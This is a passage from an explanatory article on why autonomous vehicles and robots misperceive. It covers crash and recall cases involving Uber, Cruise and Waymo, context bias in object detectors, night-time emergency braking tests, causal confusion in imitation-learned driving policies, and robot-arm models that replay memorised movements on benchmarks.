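Memory can also prolong a perception error. If a detector mistakes a pedestrian's wave for an order to stop, a reactive car hesitates for a fraction of a second, but a car that stores the order could block the junction until something cancels it. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring the same reading over several images before the car stores anything, though the car might then fail to record a very quick gesture.

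AutoSpies concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the order, but the published accounts do not identify the part of the software that failed. At least three explanations fit:

- The tracker deleted the officer, and the order went with the track.
- The tracker kept the officer, but the software treated the order as valid only while it could see the gesture.
- The order was still in memory, but the planner gave more weight to the clear intersection.

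A longer deletion time would fix only the first of these. In all three, the car at first responded correctly to the officer, which suggests an interpretation fault, where the robot acts on the wrong meaning of a correct reading.

An earlier Waymo recall shows that a car may move off too soon for reasons other than forgetting something. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The software had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, it began to treat the waiting car as an obstruction and prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped.

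The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Better memory would not have helped, because the bus was still displaying its signal. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Software can also lose an object's history while the object is in full view. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at a little over 40 mph, so she was roughly 100 metres away.

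The software never settled on what she was. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out the sequence, in seconds before the impact:

- 5.6 seconds: radar detected her, and the software labelled her a vehicle.
- 5.2 seconds: lidar detected her, and the label was "other".
- 4.2 to 2.7 seconds: the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other".
- 2.6 seconds: the label became "bicycle".
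- 1.5 seconds: the label went back to "other", and the software planned to steer around her.
- 1.2 seconds: the label was "bicycle" again. She was now fully in the car's lane, and steering around her was no longer possible.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. With no record of her movement, it predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for the software to record new positions, it predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane, like a vehicle or a cyclist travelling with the traffic. It never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

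The label also influenced the prediction because, as Fortune (2019) reported, the NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. Keeping her full history might therefore not have been enough if the software still predicted that she would follow a lane. But the history would have shown her moving steadily sideways, whether the software labeled her a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. A tracker can keep one history of an object's motion and revise the label separately.

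Once the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because the software produced false alarms, and the company relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in. By the end of that second, it was too late to avoid her.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticises Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of operators. The software faults explain why the car did not slow down by itself, but the NTSB did not treat them as the whole explanation for the collision.

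Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the new software would handle an unfamiliar situation.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

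Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes. Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The serious errors came afterwards. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and got the taxi's own position wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

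As a result, the software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its stored response to that kind of crash was to pull over. Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a minor side impact, but with a person under the car, the only safe choice was to stay still.

Exponent also found that a camera on the left side of the taxi captured the woman's lower legs and feet. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. So the taxi's world model no longer contained a person in danger, even though its sensors still picked up part of her.

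The tracking history could have supplied the missing context. Just before the impact, the taxi had a good track of a person directly ahead. The track then ended at the front of the taxi, and no sensor showed her moving away, so she was most likely against the car or beneath it. A tracker that deletes unseen objects after a fixed time does not make this inference. A safer rule would keep the car stopped after a collision until it had accounted for everyone it was tracking nearby, although this would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a harmless bump.

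A second commissioned report, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, examined how Cruise had informed the authorities. Cruise played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in several meetings, but transmission problems kept some officials from seeing the pullover maneuver. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging aloud. The law firm found no proof that they intended to mislead regulators.

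California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Many of the company's leaders lost their jobs, and Cruise then cut its workforce by 24%, according to Koopman (2024), an analysis of the crash that draws on both reports.

### When the record is out of date

A robot can also fail by keeping information for too long. For example, a map may show a lane as open an hour after a road crew closed it, or as closed after the crew has reopened it.

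A robot needs a rule for how much to trust an old map entry, much as it needs a deletion time for tracks. Suppose a map shows a lane as open, and entries like this are right 99% of the time. A detector then reports a row of cones across the lane. It reports such rows 90% of the time when they exist and 2% of the time when they don't. By Bayes' rule, one report raises the probability that the lane is closed from 1% to 31%. A second, independent report raises it to 95%.

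Now suppose the engineers assumed the map was right 99.99% of the time. Two reports would raise the probability only to 17%, and the car would need a third to reach 90%. The car gets closer to the cones while it waits for each extra report. This calculation, too, assumes the reports are independent.

How much a car should trust a map entry also depends on the entry's age. If 1% of lanes changed every day, a map that was accurate when made would still be correct for 99% of lanes after one day, but only 74% after 30 days. Kerbs change much more slowly, and temporary closures much faster. A car that stores the date of each entry can trust an old kerb entry while checking an old lane closure.

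Updating a map can also be a safety measure. In 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because their software could let them slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, according to NHTSA. All the affected cars had the interim update by 20 April. Such map changes need upkeep, because a flood warning for a road is out of date once the water drains.

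Software errors, as well as outdated maps, can send a self-driving car into a closed road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones to software that failed to recognise the zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard.

The harm from an outdated record depends on what the robot does because of it. A car that acts on a traffic officer's stop signal for too long holds up traffic, while one that acts on an old signal to proceed may drive into a junction after the officer has started sending other cars through. A permission should therefore usually expire sooner than a prohibition. The difference is smaller on a motorway, where stopping without a reason is also dangerous.

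Warehouse robots have the same problem with their costmaps. If someone removes a pallet while the robot is elsewhere, the costmap may still show the pallet until the robot's sensors cover that part of the floor again. The robot then makes a short detour around empty floor. If someone puts a pallet down, the costmap shows clear floor, and the robot plans a route through the pallet. It then has to detect the pallet on the way and replan, or rely on its safety scanner to stop it in time.

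## How learned detectors come to depend on an object's surroundings

A tracker can keep track of a pedestrian behind a van only if the detector detected her before she disappeared. A detector sometimes misses a person in plain view because she is standing where people rarely stand in its training images. This recognition fault results from the way engineers train detectors.

### Why training rewards context

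Engineers train a detector on a large set of images in which people have drawn and labelled a box around each object. The network predicts boxes and labels for each image, and a formula measures how far these are from the human ones. The training software then slightly adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the network's average error on those images is low.

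A detector can learn to use any cue that lowers its average error in training, whether inside or outside the object's bounding box. Cars are usually on roads and keyboards are usually in front of monitors, so a network that uses the road or the monitor makes fewer mistakes. Each layer of a network combines information from different parts of the image, so the numbers that describe an object in the later layers also reflect its surroundings. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, found this mixing in both of the main designs: convolutional networks, which repeatedly combine neighbouring pixels, and transformers, which can combine distant parts of an image directly.

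A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. The stripes of a crossing are a shortcut for detecting pedestrians because people often walk on crossings, but a person on a motorway is also a pedestrian. Networks that steer a robot can learn shortcuts too.

### A worked example

Suppose a camera picks up a dark, upright, blurry shape. Judged by its appearance alone, the shape favours "pedestrian" by 20 to 1, meaning that a pedestrian is 20 times as likely to produce it as anything else in the scene. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the odds that applied before anyone looked at the shape:

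- At a crossing, the prior odds might be 1:10. The new odds are 20:10, which is a probability of 20/30, or about 0.67.
- On a motorway, the prior odds might be 1:1,000. The new odds are 20:1,000, which is a probability of 20/1,020, or about 0.02.

With a threshold of 0.25, the software reports the pedestrian at the crossing and discards the one on the motorway, even though the two look the same. To pass the threshold, the shape would have to favour "pedestrian" by 333 to 1 on the motorway, but only by about 3.3 to 1 at the crossing.

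The same numbers show why training pushes a network towards this behaviour. A common training penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. Suppose half of these blurry shapes are at crossings and half are on motorways. A network that ignores the location does best by giving every shape a probability of 0.34, and its average penalty is 0.64. A network that uses the location gives 0.67 at crossings and 0.02 on motorways, and its average penalty is 0.37.

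If the prior odds are right, it is reasonable for the detector to classify the shape on the motorway as not a person, because 50 out of 51 such shapes are not people. But the training penalty is the same for a missed pedestrian as for a false alarm. A car should brake for a 2% chance of a pedestrian if hitting someone is more than 50 times as bad as braking unnecessarily.

The odds may also be wrong. After a crash, people get out of their cars and stand on the motorway, so the true odds might be closer to 1:10. A network could also use stopped cars and hazard lights as context to raise its estimate, but only if its training images include enough scenes like this.

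Some researchers have deliberately built the calculation into a detector. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, multiplied the detector's score for each possible label by how often that object appeared in that type of scene, and chose the label with the highest product. On photographs of partly hidden groceries in a single home, this raised the share of correct reports only from 70.3% to 71.0%. The rule can also make the correct label impossible to choose. Cartons of orange juice made up 21% of the objects in the refrigerator and none of those in the cupboard, so the rule multiplies the score for "orange juice" by zero in the cupboard, however clear the picture is.

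### Swapping the background

*Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017) showed that favourable surroundings also raise the confidence scores of badly placed boxes, which may explain why context sometimes makes detection worse. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted objects from one photograph into another and found that moving the pasted object slightly could change its label and the labels of other objects. *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024) examined how a detector trained on street scenes links objects to their backgrounds.

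In the most detailed test so far, *ContextShift* (June 2026), Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar tested five detectors of different designs on images made from 4,952 photographs in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. In some images they moved, turned, shrank or enlarged one object. In others they kept all the objects and replaced the background with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise. The published set of 131,885 images includes unaltered copies for comparison.

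Some of these changes are weak tests of context because they also alter how the object itself looks. Turning an object raised missed detections by 94% on average, and shrinking it raised them by 106%. Moving an object within the same scene is a cleaner test, and it raised misses by only 16%.

The most informative experiment used real backgrounds. The researchers took 1,079 photographs that each contained one labelled object, cut out the object, and pasted it onto 30 photographs of other places. They softened the object's edges and adjusted its brightness by up to 15%, but made no other changes to it. They generated these images during testing and did not store them in the published set. Each detector used a threshold of 0.25. The table shows the change from the original photographs.

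| Detector | Missed detections | False alarms | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |

A detector that missed 10 objects in 100 before the swap would miss between 19 and 33 after an increase of 90% to 227%. When the detectors missed an object, they usually failed to report it rather than confusing it with something else. The researchers chose new backgrounds that contained no detectable objects, which left less to mistake for one and helps explain why false alarms fell.

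When the researchers kept all the objects in each photograph and measured the effect on one of them, misses rose by much less, by between 24% and 72%. This may be because the other objects supply some of the missing context, as a car might for the person standing next to it. Street scenes usually contain many objects, so these lower figures are probably the better guide to them.

### Why the best background was a neutral one

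Zlotnikov and colleagues also measured how well each object suited its new background. They ran a separate detector over about 1.8 million photographs of places and counted how often each type of object appeared in each type of place. From these counts they calculated a compatibility score:

score = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log₂ P(o, p)

Here P(o) is the share of photographs that contain the object, P(p) is the share that show the place, and P(o, p) is the share that show both. Suppose 10% of photographs contain a car, 2% show a car park, and 1.8% show a car park with a car in it. The pair occurs nine times as often as it would by chance, and the score is 0.55. A score of zero means the object and the place are unrelated, and a negative score means they occur together less often than they would by chance. In the researchers' data, a pizza scored 0.87 in a pizzeria, about zero in an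 indoor pub and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

Detectors did best at scores near zero and got worse in both directions, so more familiar surroundings did not always help. The researchers suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns for very familiar places. For example, a detector may have learned how large a car in a car park usually looks, how the light falls on it and which way it faces, and a car pasted into the scene breaks these patterns.

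That explanation suggests that pasting may have caused the whole effect, so they repeated the analysis on unaltered photographs. They sorted 36,335 objects into five equal groups by compatibility, and detectors again did best on the middle group. Detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible group than in the middle one, and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible group. The pasting experiment also gave the same general pattern with five blending methods, from a crude cut-out to heavy smoothing.

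The check on real photographs makes it unlikely that the harm from unfamiliar places is only an effect of pasting. It supports the idea of narrow expectations less strongly, because cars in a real car park are often small or half hidden behind other cars. That would also increase misses, and sorting by compatibility does not separate these causes.

### Objects that produce no box at all

In the worked example, the motorway lowered the pedestrian's score from 0.67 to 0.02. If detectors worked this way, engineers could recover the missed pedestrians by lowering the threshold. Zlotnikov and colleagues tested this by examining the boxes detectors produce before applying a threshold. They counted an object as having a candidate if any box with a score of at least 0.01 matched its position reasonably well.

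On the least compatible backgrounds, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%, while the scores of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3% on average. On the most compatible backgrounds, the declines were 9.9% and 0.6%. Lowering the threshold recovered some missed objects, but many had no matching box even at 0.01.

Bayes' rule is therefore better at explaining why training rewards the use of context than at describing what happens inside a detector. A smooth calculation of odds should leave many objects with middling scores, but most objects either kept a high score or disappeared. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because with a cut-off of 0.01, a box with a score of 0.001 looks the same as no box at all. In either case, the tracker has no usable box from which to start a track.

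### Training on altered images

If a detector learns to expect objects in certain places, engineers can try training it on images of those objects in other places. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of training images. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on its usual 118,000 photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. They made eight versions of the detector, each with a different kind of alteration, and tested them on 990 photographs kept out of training.

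All eight versions did better than the ordinary one on unaltered photographs, so making the detector more robust did not reduce its everyday accuracy. Average precision rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, and misses fell by 9% to 22%.

Training on swapped backgrounds improved the detector's performance on them only slightly. The researchers divided each version's average precision on altered images by its normal level, so a score of 1 means no loss. On swapped backgrounds, the ordinary version scored 0.346 and the version trained on them scored 0.385. These scores are best compared only with each other, because the published YOLO26M scored 0.93 in the main experiment.

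The researchers also report that training on swapped backgrounds raised the average score on the other four kinds of alteration by 11.3 percentage points. But they compare the retrained version's average over those four kinds with the ordinary version's average over all five, including swapped backgrounds, which were by far the hardest. Over the same four kinds, the ordinary version averages 0.872 and the retrained one 0.879. This kind of augmentation takes little effort and seems to help, but most of the problem remained.

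### Street scenes

COCO contains many pictures of kitchens, animals and sports, so it only loosely represents road scenes. Two experiments used images recorded by cars.

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) cut the cars, people and other objects out of Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and placed them on random backgrounds (*Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*). Average precision, out of 100, fell from 65.4 to 43.1 for a standard detector, from 70.1 to 50.7 for a detector designed to cope with new conditions, and from 39.9 to 9.2 for a smaller network. Random backgrounds are an extreme test because they can place objects in settings where a robotaxi would never encounter them.

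The researchers blame part of the effect on pooling, a step that merges neighbouring values in the network. Ordinary pooling can merge values from a pedestrian with values from the road behind her. Their alternative pools objects and background separately, and scored 73.6 on the original images and 59.8 on random backgrounds. But it needs an accurate outline of every object, even when the detector is in use. When the researchers enlarged the outlines by a factor of 1.2, the score on the original images fell to 53.8. A car does not have these outlines in advance, so the method is more useful for diagnosing the fault than for repairing it.

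*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that search for whatever a short text describes, such as "object on the street". The researchers used an image generator to make 2,000 copies of each selected road photograph, adding an unusual object at a random place on the road in each copy. The missed objects formed clusters, so a detector could find almost everything in one part of the road and overlook objects in another. The clusters also appeared when every added object was a robot. The researchers concluded that an object's location mattered more than what it was.

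The blind spots varied between scenes and between detectors, so engineers can't simply list them. The apparent effect of location may also come from differences in relative size, shadows or road texture across an image. The researchers used the same size of box everywhere, so an object far down the road looked too large for its distance.

### What context contributes

Context is often useful evidence, so these results don't necessarily mean that engineers should make detectors ignore the background. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 265 publications and describes how surroundings help with detecting small, blurred and partly hidden objects. In a poor image, a keyboard may be hard to recognise by itself but easy on a desk in front of a monitor. King and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each type of scene, which raised the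 detection rate for their hidden groceries from 70.3% to 85.5%.

Meivar and Avidan measured how much accuracy networks lose when an object's surroundings are removed. They gave a network one object and had it search about 845,000 others for the closest match, which counted as correct if it was the same type of object. They then painted everything outside the object grey and repeated the search. Across ten networks, accuracy fell to between 28% and 67% of its original level. Without the background, one network matched a bench to an aeroplane and a frisbee to a cake.

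Accuracy fell most for small objects. On average, it dropped to 20% of its original level for the smallest third of objects and to 80% for the largest third. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so her surroundings are most useful to a detector when she is far away, which is also when early detection is most valuable.

The researchers gave the network the exact outline of each object, so the search task differs from detection, in which the network must find the object itself. The grey paint also acted as context. When a search failed, the network's description of the object had usually become more like its descriptions of objects on plain backgrounds. An engineer who blanks out the background therefore replaces it with one that is unfamiliar to the network.

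Training a network to depend less on context can work better than hiding the context while the network is in use. Meivar and Avidan added a small component trained to give stable descriptions as the background disappeared. The component improved searches for the same object in full photographs. A sensible aim is therefore a detector that uses the background when an object is unclear but still reports a clear object even when it is somewhere unexpected.

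### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

A detector can fail when the surroundings are unfamiliar, or when a person looks unlike the people in its training images. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers, tested the second case with automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when its driver fails to react. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night-time tests of three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester.

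Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers tested every outfit using low beams with no street lighting, with 10 lux of light on the crossing, and with 20 lux, the level the US government recommends. They also did one set of runs with high beams and black clothes.

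The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. The table shows how much each car slowed on average with low beams and 20 lux of light. A figure of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 39% | 84% | 100% |
| White | 62% | 32% | 100% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 100% |

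The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, at any light level. Strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a walking person, and road workers wear something similar. The Subaru's only collision was also with the dummy in this outfit, at 10 lux, after it had slowed by 82%.

The full study, Kidd and Spivey's *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), covers 167 runs, with no more than three for each combination of car, outfit, lighting and direction of crossing. The researchers stopped early when a car clearly responded or clearly didn't, and they ran no statistical tests. The complete lack of response to the strips is hard to explain by chance, but small differences between other outfits may mean little.

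The tests measured braking rather than detection, so they cannot show why the cars failed. A system may have detected the dummy but not braked. If it did miss the dummy, glare from the strips may have overwhelmed the camera. Kidd and Spivey suggest another possibility, that the detector failed to recognize the separate bright pieces as a person, and IIHS says the cause is unclear. The researchers also did not vary the background, so the results show sensitivity to clothing rather than to surroundings. The strips were on black clothes and might have a different effect on the bright orange or yellow that road workers usually wear.

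One plausible explanation is that the system relies on a shortcut. The dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a manufacturer that tunes its system to pass such tests may end up with one that recognises the dummy better than it recognises people. Kidd and Spivey raise this concern and recommend that testing organisations vary the dummies' clothing.

AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports that car safety systems avoided 60% of night-time collisions in 2025 tests by the motoring organisation AAA, up from none in 2019. But high-visibility clothing still had mixed effects, from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

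### Lidar, radar and video

Most of the experiments on the effect of backgrounds used single photographs, but a driverless car combines several sensors over time. Lidar should reduce the problem, because a person reflects laser pulses just as well on a motorway as on a crossing. Even if the software cannot identify the object, it can detect that something solid is in the lane.

Networks that label objects in lidar data also learn from context. Engineers often enlarge a lidar training set by copying the points from a labelled object into other scans. Hu, Duan and Ma (2022), in *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection*, argue that this often puts objects in unreasonable places and teaches the detector the wrong context. They placed copies only where an object could plausibly be, and report an improvement of up to 8% in average precision. *Resolving Class Imbalance for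 LiDAR-based Object Detector by Dynamic Weight Average* (2022) describes a similar problem with copied pedestrians that end up on the roadway, where people are rarely seen.

This advice conflicts with the approach in *ContextShift*, which deliberately included unlikely places. Both approaches can raise the score on ordinary test data, where most objects are in their usual places. But a lidar detector trained only on pedestrians in sensible places may be worse at finding one on a motorway, and this could go unnoticed if its average score is good.

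Radar did not prevent every failure in the IIHS tests. All three cars used cameras, and two also had radar. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed before hitting the dummy with reflective strips, so at least one car with radar failed. How the software combines the sensors matters as much as having them. If it brakes only when the camera confirms what the radar has detected, the car still won't brake for anything the camera misses.

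Video gives the detector more chances to find an object, though the same cause may make it miss repeatedly, as with the fallen cone in the snow. Video helps mainly because the object looks larger as the car approaches, which makes detection depend less on context. The detector may then find the object late instead of missing it completely.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian at a crossing once she is 20 pixels tall in the image, but on a motorway only once she is 40 pixels tall. An object looks twice as tall at half the distance, so a pedestrian detected 100 metres away at a crossing would be detected only 50 metres away on the motorway. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 mph) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 30²/(2 × 8) = 56 metres to stop, which is 6 metres more than it has. At city speeds, 50 metres might be enough.

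None of these experiments tested a driverless car's complete perception system, so their percentages are not failure rates for such a system. Engineers could measure the effect of surroundings on a complete system more directly by putting the same dummy on a crossing and on a closed stretch of motorway, and comparing the distances at which the system first detects it.

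## How learned control policies follow the wrong cue

A detector identifies objects, and another part of the robot controls how it responds to them. Engineers increasingly train a network for this second task as well, and that network can also learn shortcuts. It may fail to brake for a pedestrian who is clearly visible in the image, because some other cue predicted braking better in its training data.

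### The brake light on the dashboard

The most common way to train such a policy is imitation learning. A person drives the car or guides the robot arm while software records each observation and the action the person took. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, engineers train a network to predict the action from the observation, as they would train a detector to predict a label.

Control differs from detection because each action changes what the sensors measure next. If a car brakes, its next camera images show it moving more slowly. Observations therefore reflect earlier actions. In the training recordings, a competent driver chose those actions, but once the policy is in control, it chooses them itself.

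*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a learned policy following the wrong cue. Two identical networks learn from the same recordings of a person driving. One receives images of the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked.

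Two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver, but only the first can see the light that indicates braking. In the recordings, the light is on whenever the driver is holding the brake, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When that network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so it never gets the cue to start braking. The second network has to rely on the road ahead, including any pedestrians, and it drives well. Both networks did well in training, so comparing their training scores would not reveal this difference.

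This mistake, called causal confusion, occurs when the policy treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as the reason for it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) explains the example through a hidden common cause, the hazard on the road, which made the driver brake and, through the braking, turned on the light.

De Haan and colleagues illustrated the effect with the dashboard example and also produced it in experiments. They trained networks on simple control tasks and video games, and in one version they added the player's previous action to the input. In the games, this action appeared as a small symbol on the screen. The networks could have ignored it, but those that received it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the symbol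 was better than the one without it at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings, but worse at playing the game.

### Copying the last action

Even without a brake light, a policy can infer its last action from a few past frames, which show whether the car was slowing down. A driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is almost certainly still braking.

Suppose a camera records ten frames a second for an hour, and the driver brakes 20 times. That gives 36,000 frames, but the driver's action changes only 40 times, at the start and end of each spell of braking. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts the driver's action correctly in 35,960 frames, or 99.9%, but in a real car it would never start braking. A policy that bases each action on the road ahead might match the driver in only 98% of frames and drive far better, but training would favour the policy that repeats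 the previous action.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study that show this pattern in a realistic driving game. One policy received the car's recent path and the other did not. The policy with the history predicted the human driver's actions better, but it covered a distance of 145, against 269 for the other, and averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs.

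Past frames may contain a police officer's signal that a car must remember, but they also reveal the car's previous action, which is much easier for a network to use. The network learns to use the signal rather than copy the previous action only if the recordings include enough moments when copying gives the wrong answer.

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their driving network a single image, a route instruction and the car's current speed. It had no past frames, but the network could still infer from the speed what the car had been doing. At ten frames a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces about 300 frames of a stationary car, and the driver sets off in only the last of them. A speed of zero therefore becomes a strong cue for staying still. Once the policy stops the car, staying still keeps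 the speed at zero, and the car may not move off when the light turns green.

The researchers called this the inertia problem. They tested their policies in a driving simulator and counted the runs that failed after the car stood still for at least eight seconds with no throttle. The share of these failures rose as they added training data. In most conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours of driving did better than those trained on 100. The extra hours were mostly ordinary driving, which strengthened the misleading link between low speed and staying still.

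As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well as choose an action. This encouraged it to use visible signs of how fast a car should be going, such as a clear road or a green light. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck. Codevilla and colleagues note that a system with a separate traffic-light detector avoids this confusion but cannot recover if the detector misses something.

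Later researchers have mostly tried to make copying harder. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one method that removes the car's past positions from half the training examples, and another that penalises a policy for using leaked information about past actions. De Haan and colleagues instead looked for the true causes by experiment. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then either ran it with different subsets or asked an expert what to do where the subsets disagreed most. In their tests, this worked better than randomly hiding inputs, but experimenting with a half-trained policy is much harder to justify on a public road than in a game.

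The problem persists with newer kinds of network. *BPP* (2026), a paper on robots that need to remember earlier parts of a task, gives misleading correlations as the conventional explanation for why past frames make policies worse. It proposes using a few key past frames, which should also leave out many of the frames that reveal the last action.

### Robot arms that replay their training

The vision-language-action models that control many robot arms also learn largely from demonstrations. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Many models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and by too little to notice. A model can therefore score well by repeating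 memorised movements.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one feature of the tasks at a time. They moved the external camera, started the arm in a different pose, moved objects or added distracting ones, changed the textures of the table and room, reworded the instruction, varied the lighting, or added image noise. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts for four of the models.

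| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Background | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 80.0 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 78.5 | 61.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 92.4 | 81.5 |

Moving the external camera caused some of the largest drops in success rate. It changes where everything appears in the image, so a policy that has linked image positions to arm movements reaches for the wrong place. A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because its view does not depend on the external camera's position. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, succeeded in 59.7% of attempts after the external camera moved, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera.

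New backgrounds did less harm to the better models, but the researchers only changed the textures of the same scene. The detector tests, where backgrounds had a large effect, moved objects to entirely different places.

OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by only about 16 percentage points when the wording of its instructions changed, largely because it ignored them. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success rate barely changed on one group of tasks and fell substantially only on long tasks with several steps. They also kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

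Zhou and colleagues found the same failure in three models. When they replaced the instruction with a meaningless string of letters, the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. When they removed the bottle, the arm followed a memorised movement to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing, even though it had a camera image of the empty space. Herbert, the can-collecting robot from the 1980s, could not have made this mistake, because its hand closed only when something broke the beam between its fingers.

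Performance fell sharply when the researchers moved objects further from their usual positions or changed the task. The strongest model, π0.5, still succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks with moved objects, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports an overall success rate of 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 percentage points above π0.5. Its model succeeded in 96.2% of attempts when the arm started in a different pose, a change that had reduced π0's success rate to 6.6%. But its success rate was only 60.9% after camera changes and 58.4% after changes to the object layout. The model in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) did better on both, with 69.7% and 82.1%, by expressing movements relative to a frame that depends on the current observation instead of in fixed coordinates. It succeeded in 66.0% of attempts when the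 arm's starting pose changed.

A model can rank well overall and still fail almost completely under one condition. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus but succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts when the camera moved. That figure matters more than the average to a buyer whose cameras might get knocked out of position.

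### How a dataset teaches the shortcut

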